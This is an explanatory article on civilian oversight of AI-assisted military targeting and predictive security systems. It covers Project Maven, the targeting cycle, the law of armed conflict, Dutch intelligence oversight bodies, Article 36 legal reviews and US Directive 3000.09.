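# Civilian oversight of AI-assisted targeting and predictive security systems

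## What the systems do and what civilian oversight means

Civilian oversight of AI-assisted targeting and predictive security systems means scrutiny and control by people outside the chain of command that uses them: legislators, inspectors, judges and the public. Armed forces use these systems to find, rank and propose targets. Police and border agencies use related software to score people or places by the likelihood of future crime or threats, and use the scores when deciding whom to watch, stop or detain. In both settings, a person normally makes the final decision, but bases it on a conclusion that software helped produce.

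The war with Iran that began in late February 2026 brought the subject to wide public attention. The US military used AI more in that war than in any earlier conflict, according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom also build AI into targeting work. Israel's reported use of a system named Lavender in Gaza had drawn heavy criticism before the Iran war. The American case has the fullest public record, though much of it relies on a single book, *Project Maven* (2026), by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

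### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The military had more cameras than people to watch the footage. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his staff often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, which sells software for combining data, replaced it.

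The name "Maven" now covers two things that press reports often confuse. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Washington think tank CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole Pentagon programme, including its image-recognition models. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir-built platform that displays those models' output alongside many other data feeds and lets users act on what they see.

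According to Manson, the image-recognition models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha, and most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, reports that Maven's software picked out a vehicle 300 metres away that human watchers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm. As far as the published account shows, the software found the vehicle but did not establish who was in it, and people judged that the occupants were a threat. The public learned of Maven's part only when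 Manson's book appeared, more than six years later.

The platform has since spread through the US forces. A Pentagon official told a conference in September 2026 that it had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Manson had spoken of more than 25,000 accounts as late as March, so the two counts may not measure the same thing. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that by the end of September the platform become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the defence budget.

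By then, software meant to help people watch video was being used to choose and strike targets. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this "intention creep" and trace it to operators who experimented with the software. A lawyer's approval of the original use does not cover the new one.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later still. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks, and Claude went on to power the platform's language functions. A contract dispute has since put Anthropic's role in doubt. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, swore in a court filing that a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had also contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran strikes. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military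 AI* (2026) describes that filing.

These language models let an analyst ask questions in ordinary language, search for patterns across thousands of detections and request possible courses of action. Much of the public evidence for this comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations and from former officials, so it is uncertain how far units rely on the models in combat. Their output is also harder to check than that of image recognition. An analyst can compare the label "truck" with the picture, but has no such picture for checking a paragraph about what an enemy unit intends. Language models also sometimes invent facts and citations.

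### One target, step by step

Militaries organise attacks in a targeting cycle, which soldiers and journalists often call the kill chain. Doctrines differ, but Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condense several of them into four phases:

1. commanders set the aims of the effort;
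2. staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack;
3. forces locate the target and strike it;
4. analysts assess the result.

The phases overlap and loop back. Force is used only in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three.

Suppose a force equipped with Maven wants to stop rocket fire from a town. Drones and satellites send images, and computer-vision models sort them by drawing boxes around objects they recognise. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares the operator's screen to a Google Earth for war, a map covered in white dots, each with coordinates, elevation and a friend-or-foe label. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

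The label on a box can be only as specific as the categories the model can distinguish. Manson describes an early episode in which Microsoft, one of the contractors, found finer categories too hard and settled for two, "people" and "vehicles". Practised human screeners could tell a weapon on a shoulder from a basket of groceries, while the algorithms sometimes had as few as three pixels to work with. The models have improved since, but the episode shows that a label can be correct without helping to determine whether a person is a fighter, which is the question that matters.

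To answer that question, the staff must link data about a person. The platform combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and location data; Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Analysts can use this data to build a "pattern of life", a record of where someone goes and whom he meets. In the imagined town, a phone near two launch sites may belong to a member of the rocket crew or to the man who delivers bread to the street. This step carries a different risk from the imagery step because nothing on the screen looks wrong when the inference is mistaken.

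An operator then nominates the target, which means proposing it for attack. In Stanley's public demonstration of the platform, the user selects a detection and moves it into a workflow for commanders to consider. Stanley said this work had previously taken eight or nine separate systems. The time available at this stage varies widely. Staff choose deliberate targets, such as barracks, in advance, and *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a Central Command list, compiled over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise. Moving or newly found targets leave much less time, and Albergotti's sources said in March 2026 that AI was being used mostly for these.

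The next step is to match a weapon to the target. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets within reach, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This choice affects civilians as well as logistics, because the munition largely determines how much of a neighbouring house survives.

RUSI lists estimates of collateral damage, the military term for expected civilian harm, among the tasks that AI tools on the platform assist or perform. Such an estimate depends on the weapon, the structure of the building and the number of people thought to be inside. That last figure comes from the same surveillance that produced the target, so the estimate omits any family the cameras missed. Assaad and Dorsey argue that developers rarely build safeguards for this judgement into such systems, and that doing so may be technically impossible.

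A commander approves or refuses the strike. After a strike, the operator watches the effects through the same feeds, and software can help assess them. This fourth-phase assessment is meant to determine whether the attack worked. An overhead view of a collapsed roof is not enough to establish whether the attack killed civilians, which requires a separate civilian harm assessment.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the arrangement as a chain of different algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed one another. If each of five steps were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all five would be right only about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). This example is not an estimate for Maven, because real errors tend to cluster and people catch some of them. But an overseer can learn little about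 the final list's accuracy from a vendor's accuracy figure for one component.

### Why rules for autonomous weapons can miss decision support

Maven is a decision-support system, which describes, predicts and recommends but leaves the decision to a person. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition depends on what the weapon does, not on how sophisticated it is. Lundgren and Wood (2026) note in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it covers missile interceptors and even landmines. UN talks in Geneva, which have run for over a decade, produced an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons in 2026. It closely follows the American one and adds that the engagement results in loss of life.

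Most of the effort to write rules has gone into this category. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) observes that decision support has received comparatively little attention. Rules worded to apply when a weapon acts without human intervention do not cover software that produces a thousand proposals for people to approve, even if those people look only briefly. The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it addresses weapons and does not define "appropriate". Lyngaas reports that US law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions and sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain AI may enter.

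The two kinds of system also fail differently. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus can fire on it, whereas a decision-support system's mistake causes harm only if a person accepts it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. Safeguards against the direct risk concern where the weapon may operate, for how long, and whether its behaviour is predictable. Safeguards against the indirect risk concern the data and the reviewer, who may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a philosophy paper on military terminology, argues that autonomous weapons may raise fewer worries about people handing their judgement to a machine. A treaty banning all autonomous weapons could therefore leave decision support, the most common military use of AI in targeting, unaffected.

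The case against separate treatment is that both kinds of system suffer from the same unreliable recognition, and that the Geneva talks have expertise a new forum would need years to acquire. Blanchard and Bruun find that states could reasonably add decision support to those talks, start a new process, or do neither, and they leave the choice to political will. Whatever states choose, civilian oversight still needs someone to examine the data, the ranking and the number of minutes available for review, and a weapons rule will not require this.

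The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is also unclear in practice. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that Palantir representatives described to the defence publisher Janes an example in which the company's software sent a target to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot had only to release the missile. The system still counts as decision support only because the pilot takes that last step. Governments can also avoid the issue by defining autonomy narrowly. In 2017, British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the United Kingdom possessed no fully autonomous weapons.

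### Predictive security systems

Predictive security systems work in a similar way but are used domestically. For example, a police force might divide a city into small squares and give a program three years of recorded burglaries. Every Monday the program would list the twenty squares with the highest scores, and a sergeant would send patrols there. Other systems score people instead of places, such as travellers at a border.

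Predictive security systems closely resemble targeting software. Both make inferences from past data, produce a ranked list, and rely on a person to act on it. Both can also wrongly mark a person or place as a threat (a false positive), and both inherit the gaps in the data.

Police and military systems differ in what happens to the person on the list. A wrong police score may lead to a stop, a search or a night in custody. These are serious harms, but the person survives to complain, and a court can order the police to explain themselves. A wrong nomination in war can lead to the death of someone whose relatives live in another country, cannot see the classified file and seldom find a court that will hear them. Armed forces also use AI to monitor civilians in conflict zones, however, and Just Security warns that mistaken identification there can lead to restricted movement or detention as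 well as attack. An overseer has to ask what an agency does with a score before deciding which safeguards to require.

### The legal rules

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs attacks in war. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

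The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states these rules most fully. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party, but the core rules bind all states as customary law. They also bind individuals. As Assaad and Dorsey insist, a commander cannot pass the duty to verify a target to the software.

None of the rules can be reduced to a number. A model may score a man as 80 per cent likely to belong to an armed group, but the law sets no percentage at which he becomes a lawful target, and it requires attackers to treat him as a civilian in case of doubt. Proportionality requires a commander to weigh lives against military advantage, using the information available before the attack. Software can inform that judgement by counting buildings or people, but it has no agreed scale for comparing lives with military advantage.

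Human rights law governs when there is no armed conflict, and it governs ordinary policing even during a conflict. Under it, police may use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life and must arrest a suspect if they can, whereas the law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger. Human rights law also requires the state to have a legal basis and a good reason for surveillance, and to provide a remedy to people whose rights it has violated. An act based on the same score may therefore be lawful under one body of law and unlawful under the other. Both can apply at once in occupied territory and in detention during war. The United States has long disputed that its main human rights treaty obligations apply to its forces abroad.

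### Human review and civilian oversight

In spring 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, a civilian overseer, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He was describing human review, in which an operator or commander checks a recommendation before acting on it. Even if that is true, senators can conclude from his answer only that someone in the chain of command approved each strike, not what that person saw, how often they refused, or whether anyone outside the chain of command could find out.

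"Oversight" can also mean a military's review of its own work, which makes it easy to confuse with civilian oversight. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes the Israeli military's procedures for AI-assisted targets, in which later stages provide "corroboration and oversight" and legal advisers review the proposed attack. Those advisers may be rigorous, but they work within the force whose attacks they examine. CSIS also uses "oversight" for the management of Maven inside the Pentagon, which moved from one office to another in March 2026. Public debate that stops at keeping "a human in the loop" also leaves out civilian oversight.

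Human review matters a great deal, and a good overseer will spend much time on its quality. Reviewers cannot independently judge their own work, because they work under the same orders, with the same data and at the same pace as the operation. If a model is wrong in a systematic way, they may never see the cases that would reveal it. Civilian oversight exists to examine the system as a whole, including whether the force should use it, for what, under which limits, and with what result.

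### Five tests of oversight

Whether a body can do that work depends on five things. Strength in one does not make up for absence of another.

1. Access. The overseer must be able to see what the software proposed, on which data, who reviewed it and how long the review took. How many US strikes Maven's algorithms have aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified, as Shabibi notes, so nobody outside can compare those strikes with the rest.

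2. Independence. The overseer must not answer to the force or agency under examination, or to the company that sold the system. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated the Barisha strike, the Pentagon opened a second review of its own conduct and never released the results.

3. Expertise. Someone on the staff has to understand how a model fails, how a targeting cell works and what the law requires. Civilian bodies can manage technical work of this sort: in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the Pentagon lacked a framework to guide the wider command-and-control effort that Maven now serves.

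4. Timing. Scrutiny has to come while it can still affect the outcome, which means before a force fields a system, again when its use changes, and soon enough after a strike that records and witnesses still exist. Six years, the wait in the Baghdadi case, is too long for any of these.

5. Power to change or stop something. An overseer needs to be able to withhold money, impose conditions, order a remedy or suspend a use. Maven's move to a programme of record cuts both ways here, since it gives the platform steadier funding and also gives Congress a budget line that it can see, restrict or refuse.

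## Giving an overseer a mandate, access and skilled staff

A legislature that wants outside control over targeting or scoring software must first decide who will exercise that control. Five kinds of body oversee armed forces and secret services. They differ mainly in when they conduct reviews, what they can see and whether their decisions are binding.

### Five kinds of overseer

A legislative committee has the strongest mandate, because voters chose its members and the legislature controls the money, but it lacks time. In the Netherlands, the committee that receives classified information from the secret services, the CIVD, consists of the leaders of parliamentary parties. On average, they attended 87% of its activities in 2025. Party leaders have the standing to confront a minister, but they will not spend a week reading system logs. They also move into government. Dilan Yeşilgöz sat on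 the committee in November 2025 and by August 2026 was the defence minister presenting a bill to widen the services' powers. The US Congress has far more staff, yet *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, finds that it often does not receive even basic facts about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they work.

An inspector general is a permanent investigator attached to a department. The Pentagon's inspector general, which published findings on civilian harm in 2026, has auditors with security clearances and can open inquiries on its own initiative. The office is outside the units it examines but works under the Secretary of Defense, who commands them. US law lets the secretary block an inquiry that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, provided Congress is told. The president can also dismiss the inspector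 general. In January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

Specialist review bodies employ lawyers and technologists who examine what a service has done, ideally by inspecting its systems directly. They build up knowledge over years, which a committee can rarely do. They usually review actions after the event, and in most matters they can only make recommendations.

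A body that approves plans in advance can prevent harm case by case, but its view is narrow because it judges the agency's own description of each plan. A panel with hundreds of files to read may also start approving them without careful review.

Ethics advisory boards are the cheapest option. They let outsiders comment on a policy while it is still a draft and easy to change. The UK Ministry of Defence set one up for AI, chaired by the ministry's second most senior official and with no power to make decisions. The department picks the members of such a board and chooses what to show them. The board can usefully supplement the other four options, but it is not independent enough to be the only outside scrutiny.

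### The Dutch arrangement for the secret services

The Netherlands joins advance approval to later review. It has two services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD. When one of them wants to use an intrusive power, such as hacking or tapping an internet cable, it asks its minister. If the minister agrees, the file goes to the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden, or TIB, which has two members from the judiciary and one technical expert. They ask:

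- whether the power is necessary;
- whether the intrusion is proportionate to the aim;
- whether a lighter measure would do;
- whether the use is as targeted as possible;
- whether the request meets the law's formal requirements.

If TIB finds the permission unlawful, the service cannot go ahead. A permission normally lasts three months, and every renewal goes through the same test.

TIB judged 4,615 requests in 2025 and handled about 96% of them within a week. It had 17 staff at the end of the year and a budget of €2.15 million, or about €470 a request. It found 206 permissions unlawful, or 4.5%. The outcomes of those 206 cases suggest that TIB was not a rubber stamp, despite the low refusal rate. In nearly 70% of them, the services submitted a narrower or better-argued request, which TIB then approved. It never approved the other 60 or so, some of which concerned people or companies that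 the services did not consider a threat but hoped to get information from.

TIB's technical seat matters because a panel of lawyers alone would probably have approved one request that TIB refused. The MIVD had asked to hack a target and left out known technical risks. TIB already knew of those risks, and it refused because neither the minister nor the committee could weigh proportionality if the request omitted them.

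The second body, the CTIVD, checks what the services do during and after an operation. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), sets out its legal powers. It has direct access to all the services' relevant information and systems. The services' staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. It may enter premises, hire experts and choose what to investigate. It publishes its findings as far as state secrecy allows and reports the rest to the CIVD.

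Its best-documented correction concerns urgent cases, in which a minister may give permission orally provided that the papers reach TIB without delay. In July 2024 the two bodies wrote to the interior minister that this had not happened in most cases over the previous six months. The minister did not reply until September 2025, and argued that "without delay" was hard to define. TIB nevertheless reports that most urgent files now arrive as soon as possible, and that the urgent share of all requests fell from 4.8% in 2024 to 2.9% in 2025, though the letter may not account for the whole drop. In another case, the AIVD tightened its methods after the two bodies warned that its work on criminal networks risked mixing intelligence with police investigation.

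The CTIVD can do much less when a minister disagrees with it. It found that some of the services' standing cyber security partnerships with companies were unlawful because they lacked a legal basis. The ministers replied that the legal basis was sufficient, and by the end of 2025 the only concession was a promise of policy rules.

A temporary act that took effect on 1 July 2024 removed TIB's advance check on certain powers and made CTIVD's supervision of them binding instead. *Veiligheid en grondrechten in balans* (2026), a briefing by the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch technology-assessment institute, reports that one of the removed checks covered automated analysis of a type of bulk data, meaning large collections that mostly concern people under no suspicion. As of December 2025 the services had not begun to use that power, because they and the two overseers disagreed about how far the underlying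 provision reaches. Questions by members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, confirm that TIB and CTIVD took the same position in this disagreement. This dispute over one clause is the nearest thing in the Dutch record to oversight holding back an analytical tool.

The act also allowed ministers to appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. In the single appeal so far, in May 2025, the court annulled a TIB refusal because the committee had misunderstood the scope of the permission. A body that can stop an operation will sometimes be wrong, and there should be a way to correct it. However, TIB now writes much longer decisions so that they will hold up in court. TIB (2025) told parliament in a letter that the strain on a small organisation was considerable.

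DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that a draft bill of August 2026 would replace this arrangement by merging oversight of the services into a single body. TIB and CTIVD had asked for the merger, arguing that one body could follow an operation from request to result. A single body would risk having to criticise operations it had approved. In its letter, TIB points to foreign overseers that organise themselves internally to avoid this.

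They are alarmed by the rest of the bill, which would let the services designate whole organisations as adversaries and investigate people linked to them without separately assessing whether each investigation is necessary. The services could also run AI over a bulk dataset before anyone has decided whether their staff may look at it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026). Bert Hubert, who resigned as a regulator of the services in 2022 over an earlier reduction in oversight, told the outlet that he had never seen the supervisors so critical. If software has already picked out names by the time staff ask for access, the approval comes after the most consequential part of the search.

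### Whether the model could cover targeting

No public record points to a body, in the Netherlands or elsewhere, that can veto military targeting as TIB can veto the use of intelligence powers. CTIVD oversees the MIVD, so it can examine intelligence the MIVD supplies to others, but the three laws it supervises do not cover strikes by the armed forces. The foreign counterparts that TIB names, in Denmark, France, Britain, Belgium and Canada, also oversee intelligence work. Even within intelligence oversight, a working group of overseers has identified a gap in supervision where services from several countries act jointly. The same gap would arise in a coalition air campaign in which one state uses another's data for a strike.

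Part of the reason is speed, since a phone tap can usually wait a week for approval but a strike on a moving launcher cannot. The Dutch urgent procedure does not solve this because a strike cannot be reversed, whereas a service can, and must, destroy whatever it collected from an urgent tap that TIB finds unlawful.

Advance approval could still work at a higher level, for the system and its use. A minister would authorise a named tool for a stated kind of target in a stated theatre, for three months, and a panel of judges and engineers would review the authorisation. A new model version, data source or class of target would need a new request, which would catch intention creep. Renewal would depend on results. In the Dutch system, a service must report at each renewal what the earlier use produced. These reports allowed TIB to state that cable interception has so far yielded little relevant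 information for the volume of data it takes in. A targeting command could likewise report how many proposals its reviewers rejected and how many later proved wrong.

When judges approve a tool, the commander still decides on each attack. Military officers would object that judges should not share in command, but the objection has less force here than it would if judges approved single strikes. A more serious worry is that the permissions would become too broad to constrain anything. The services sampled more data streams, and a wider variety of them, when the temporary act dropped the requirement that the exploratory phase of cable interception be as targeted as possible.

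### A committee that could only advise

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems had none of these powers. The House appointed it in January 2023 for a single inquiry, and it worked from testimony and had no right to inspect a system. In its report that December, the committee urged ministers to "proceed with caution". It asked for an operational definition of autonomous weapons, human control at every stage of such a weapon's life, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, procurement rules suited to software, and a proper role for Parliament.

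The government responded in February 2024. It accepted the general call for caution, saying this was already its approach, and restated its commitments to comply with the law of armed conflict, keep humans involved as appropriate to the context, and maintain human political control of nuclear weapons. It declined to adopt an operational definition, arguing that one could quickly become outdated and hinder international talks. It also saw no need for a new treaty.

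By the time the Lords debated the report in April 2024, the committee no longer existed to follow it up. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI that gives named officials responsibility for it. That meets some of the committee's concerns, although the ministry was already working on the text. The British government had thought a definition unhelpful, but the Geneva talks agreed one in 2026. In 2025 British forces tried out ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, in Estonia. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its promoters said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The Lords had published a good deal of expert evidence, but nobody had to consult them before that trial.

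### Classification, trade secrets and exemptions

An overseer with a strong mandate still needs access to information. Classification keeps it from most legislators' staff and all of the public, and trade secrecy can keep it from the government too. A supplier may treat training data and test results as its property, and a department that bought only a licence may have no right to demand them. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself has the data it would need to monitor some of its systems. An overseer that relies on the department for access cannot see more than the department does. Trade secrecy is easier to overcome than classification because the state is the customer. It can refuse to buy unless the contract lets cleared inspectors examine the model, the test records and the logs.

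AI laws require documentation, registration and outside checks, which might have filled the gap, but three of the main instruments exclude defence, each in different terms.

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of entity uses them. A contractor that runs a targeting tool for an army is therefore also exempt. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so the Act covers the same product when a police force uses it for policing. But the entries for high-risk systems in policing and border control go into a section of the EU's database that is open to regulators and not to the public.

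The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires independent oversight bodies with adequate powers and expertise for the activities it covers. "Matters relating to national defence" are excluded altogether. For national security, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention, on the understanding that it respects international law, human rights obligations and its own democratic institutions. A government may choose to apply the convention to its secret services, but the convention provides no way to compel it to.

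In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. The order excludes "AI used in defense or national security systems", and budget-office guidance in 2024 excused the Department of Defense from listing its uses individually. The public can therefore look up many of the tools that the Department of Homeland Security uses, but not the Pentagon's. Toh and Ayoub note that the military keeps its own inventories secret. Unclassified military spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 AI projects in 2023.

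The law of armed conflict and human rights law still apply under these clauses, but the clauses remove the paperwork that would let an outsider find out whether anyone has broken those laws. Such texts need not exempt national security entirely. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data-protection treaty, expressly covers it and sets principles for independent supervision there, though the treaty had not yet entered into force when CTIVD wrote its report. Defenders of the exemptions usually argue that general AI rules suit hospitals and banks better than armies. That may be right, but it is a reason to write separate rules, which most countries have not done.

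### What an inventory would contain

An overseer cannot supervise a system without knowing that it exists. CTIVD has direct access to the services' computers, but when it turned to AI in September 2025, it began with an inquiry into roughly which applications they use and where the risks lie. An inventory would have given it this information on the first day. The inventory needs at least six entries for each system, most of which can have a public and a secret version.

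| Entry | Public from the start | Cleared overseers only | Public after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General function, such as proposing targets | Exact categories of person or object | Uses since ended |
| Supplier | Company and contract value | Model versions and limits on inspection | Versions since withdrawn |
| Data sources | Broad types, such as drone video or phone location | Particular sensors, intercepts and data brokers | Sources no longer in use |
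| Where used | Command or agency | Operations, units and number of strikes aided | Yearly totals by region |
| Approval | Office responsible and date | Legal advice and conditions | Summary of that advice |
| Last test | Date, tester and whether it passed | Error rates and conditions in which it fails | Error rates of retired versions |

The two versions should use the same identifying number for each system. A cleared overseer can then confirm that every system has an entry on the public list, and report a missing entry without describing the system.

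The objection that disclosure helps the enemy is correct for the middle column but weak for the first. An adversary who learned that a model loses track of vehicles under netting, or which intercept feeds it, would act on that at once. But the name, maker and purpose of the Maven Smart System are already public, so listing them would give Tehran or Beijing almost no new information. The listing would add only the date of the system's last test and the office that approved it, neither of which would help an adversary hide a launcher.

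However, small facts can reveal secrets when combined. A new line in the list just before an operation, for example, might reveal the operation. Publishing on fixed dates, with a lag of some months, removes most of that risk. The third column needs an automatic release date that an agency can extend only by persuading the overseer. Otherwise the information can be withheld for years, as Maven's part in the Baghdadi raid was.

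The Dutch example suggests that this kind of sorting is workable. TIB publishes exact yearly counts of requests and refusals for two working secret services, with the reasons, and puts only one subject, strategic operations, in a secret annex for the CIVD. Human Rights Watch goes further, asking for immediate transparency about the role of AI in the use of force and a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards exist. Governments at war are unlikely to agree to the moratorium, but they have much less reason to refuse the disclosures in the first column of the table.

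### Signs that a body exists only on paper

Vacancies are the easiest sign to check. The Dutch government promised CTIVD ten extra posts in 2022, but the body could not fill them until it moved into a second office in March 2025 (CTIVD, 2025). Full binding supervision of the temporary act began that October, fifteen months after the act took effect. Ministers rightly held back from applying the act in the meantime. CTIVD's complaints department could take no decisions for some of 2025 because one member had left. For scale, TIB runs on about €2 million a year, while the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029.

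An oversight body that relies on briefings can review only what the department chooses to present. To check the system independently, its staff need to be able to open it themselves and pull records that nobody selected for them. They also need someone who can read a test report, and the freedom to decide which subjects to take up.

An oversight body's refusals and corrections should be visible to outsiders. If it has approved every request for years, or its recommendations go unanswered with no deadline for a reply, outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing good work. If it learns of a new system from the newspapers, its right to information is not working.

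The last sign is a lack of complaints from the people affected. Dutch law requires ministers to consider, normally after five years, whether they can tell someone that a service used certain powers against them. *Military security service fails to brief the people it spied on* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that CTIVD found the MIVD was not doing this. People who never learn that a service watched them cannot complain, so having no complaints is not evidence that a service behaves well.

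## Checking a targeting system before it is used

An overseer can prevent the most harm before a force starts using a system, when refusing or redesigning it still takes only time and money. At this stage, lawyers review whether the force could use the system lawfully, and engineers and soldiers test how well it works and where it fails. The lawyers need the test results because they cannot judge whether the system tells soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them. Both checks normally happen inside the defence ministry, so an outside overseer has to obtain the results and decide whether the work was good enough.

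### Legal review under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer first asks whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans chemical weapons, and then whether its normal use would cause needless suffering and whether a force can aim it at military targets reliably enough. The review covers expected use in general and does not establish that any particular strike is lawful.

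More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a small minority have made a standing review procedure public. They include the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Germany, Switzerland and Australia. The United States has not joined, but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since 1974. Article 36 does not require a state to publish or share its reviews, so a parliament may never learn that one took place.

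Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers decision-support software. Some argue that it does not, because the software itself injures nobody and armies have never sent maps or binoculars for legal review. Others rely on the phrase "means or method of warfare", which covers the way a force fights as well as its weapons. A program that determines which people appear on a commander's screen, and how many per hour, changes the way a force fights even if the missile is decades old. A fuel calculator could be exempt, but the second view is more convincing for software that proposes a person, object or place for attack. Otherwise a state could review the missile, find nothing wrong with it, and never examine how the force chooses where to send it.

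A review of software can also go out of date, because a model, unlike a rifle, changes whenever its developer retrains it. Fixing one fault can create another. For example, a version that spots trucks better in dust may start to mark more buses as trucks. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* notes that US policy already requires a legal review when the military modifies an autonomous weapon. However, the directive that sets this requirement does not cover decision support.

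Military lawyers are too few to fully review every update, since suppliers may send changes weekly. They are also under political pressure. Shoker and Dorsey report in *Testing the Limits* that Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps during the Iran war. A rule that graded updates by what they change would spare the lawyers most of the work. A security patch would need only a note in the file. After retraining, engineers would rerun a fixed set of tests and show the lawyer any result that got worse. A new data source, kind of target or theatre would require a full review.

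From the legal review, an overseer should ask to see:

- the version the lawyer examined and the version now in use;
- the uses, targets and theatres that the opinion covers;
- the test results the lawyer had at the time;
- any conditions, and the name of the official who checks them;
- the number of recent reviews that ended in a refusal or a changed design.

Governments often treat legal advice as privileged, but a summary of its scope and conditions would answer most of these questions without revealing the lawyer's reasoning. The number of refusals is the most informative item, because a ministry that cannot point to any refusal or redesign may be consulting its lawyers after it has spent the money.

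### Directive 3000.09 and its rewrite

The United States adds a second layer of review for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's original directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had one annex on testing and another on the review of certain weapons. The current version took effect on 25 January 2023 and set up a working group on autonomous weapons (Emmons 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*).

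The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, but it bans neither. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive does not cover Maven because Maven is decision-support software.

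An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the under secretary responsible for research at the first review and the one responsible for acquisition at the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, and so are some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attack. The deputy secretary can waive either or both reviews if there is an urgent military need, Breaking Defense reported.

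Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Publishing yearly counts of approvals, refusals and waivers would not reveal any weapon's design, and the Dutch TIB already publishes comparable counts for secret intelligence work.

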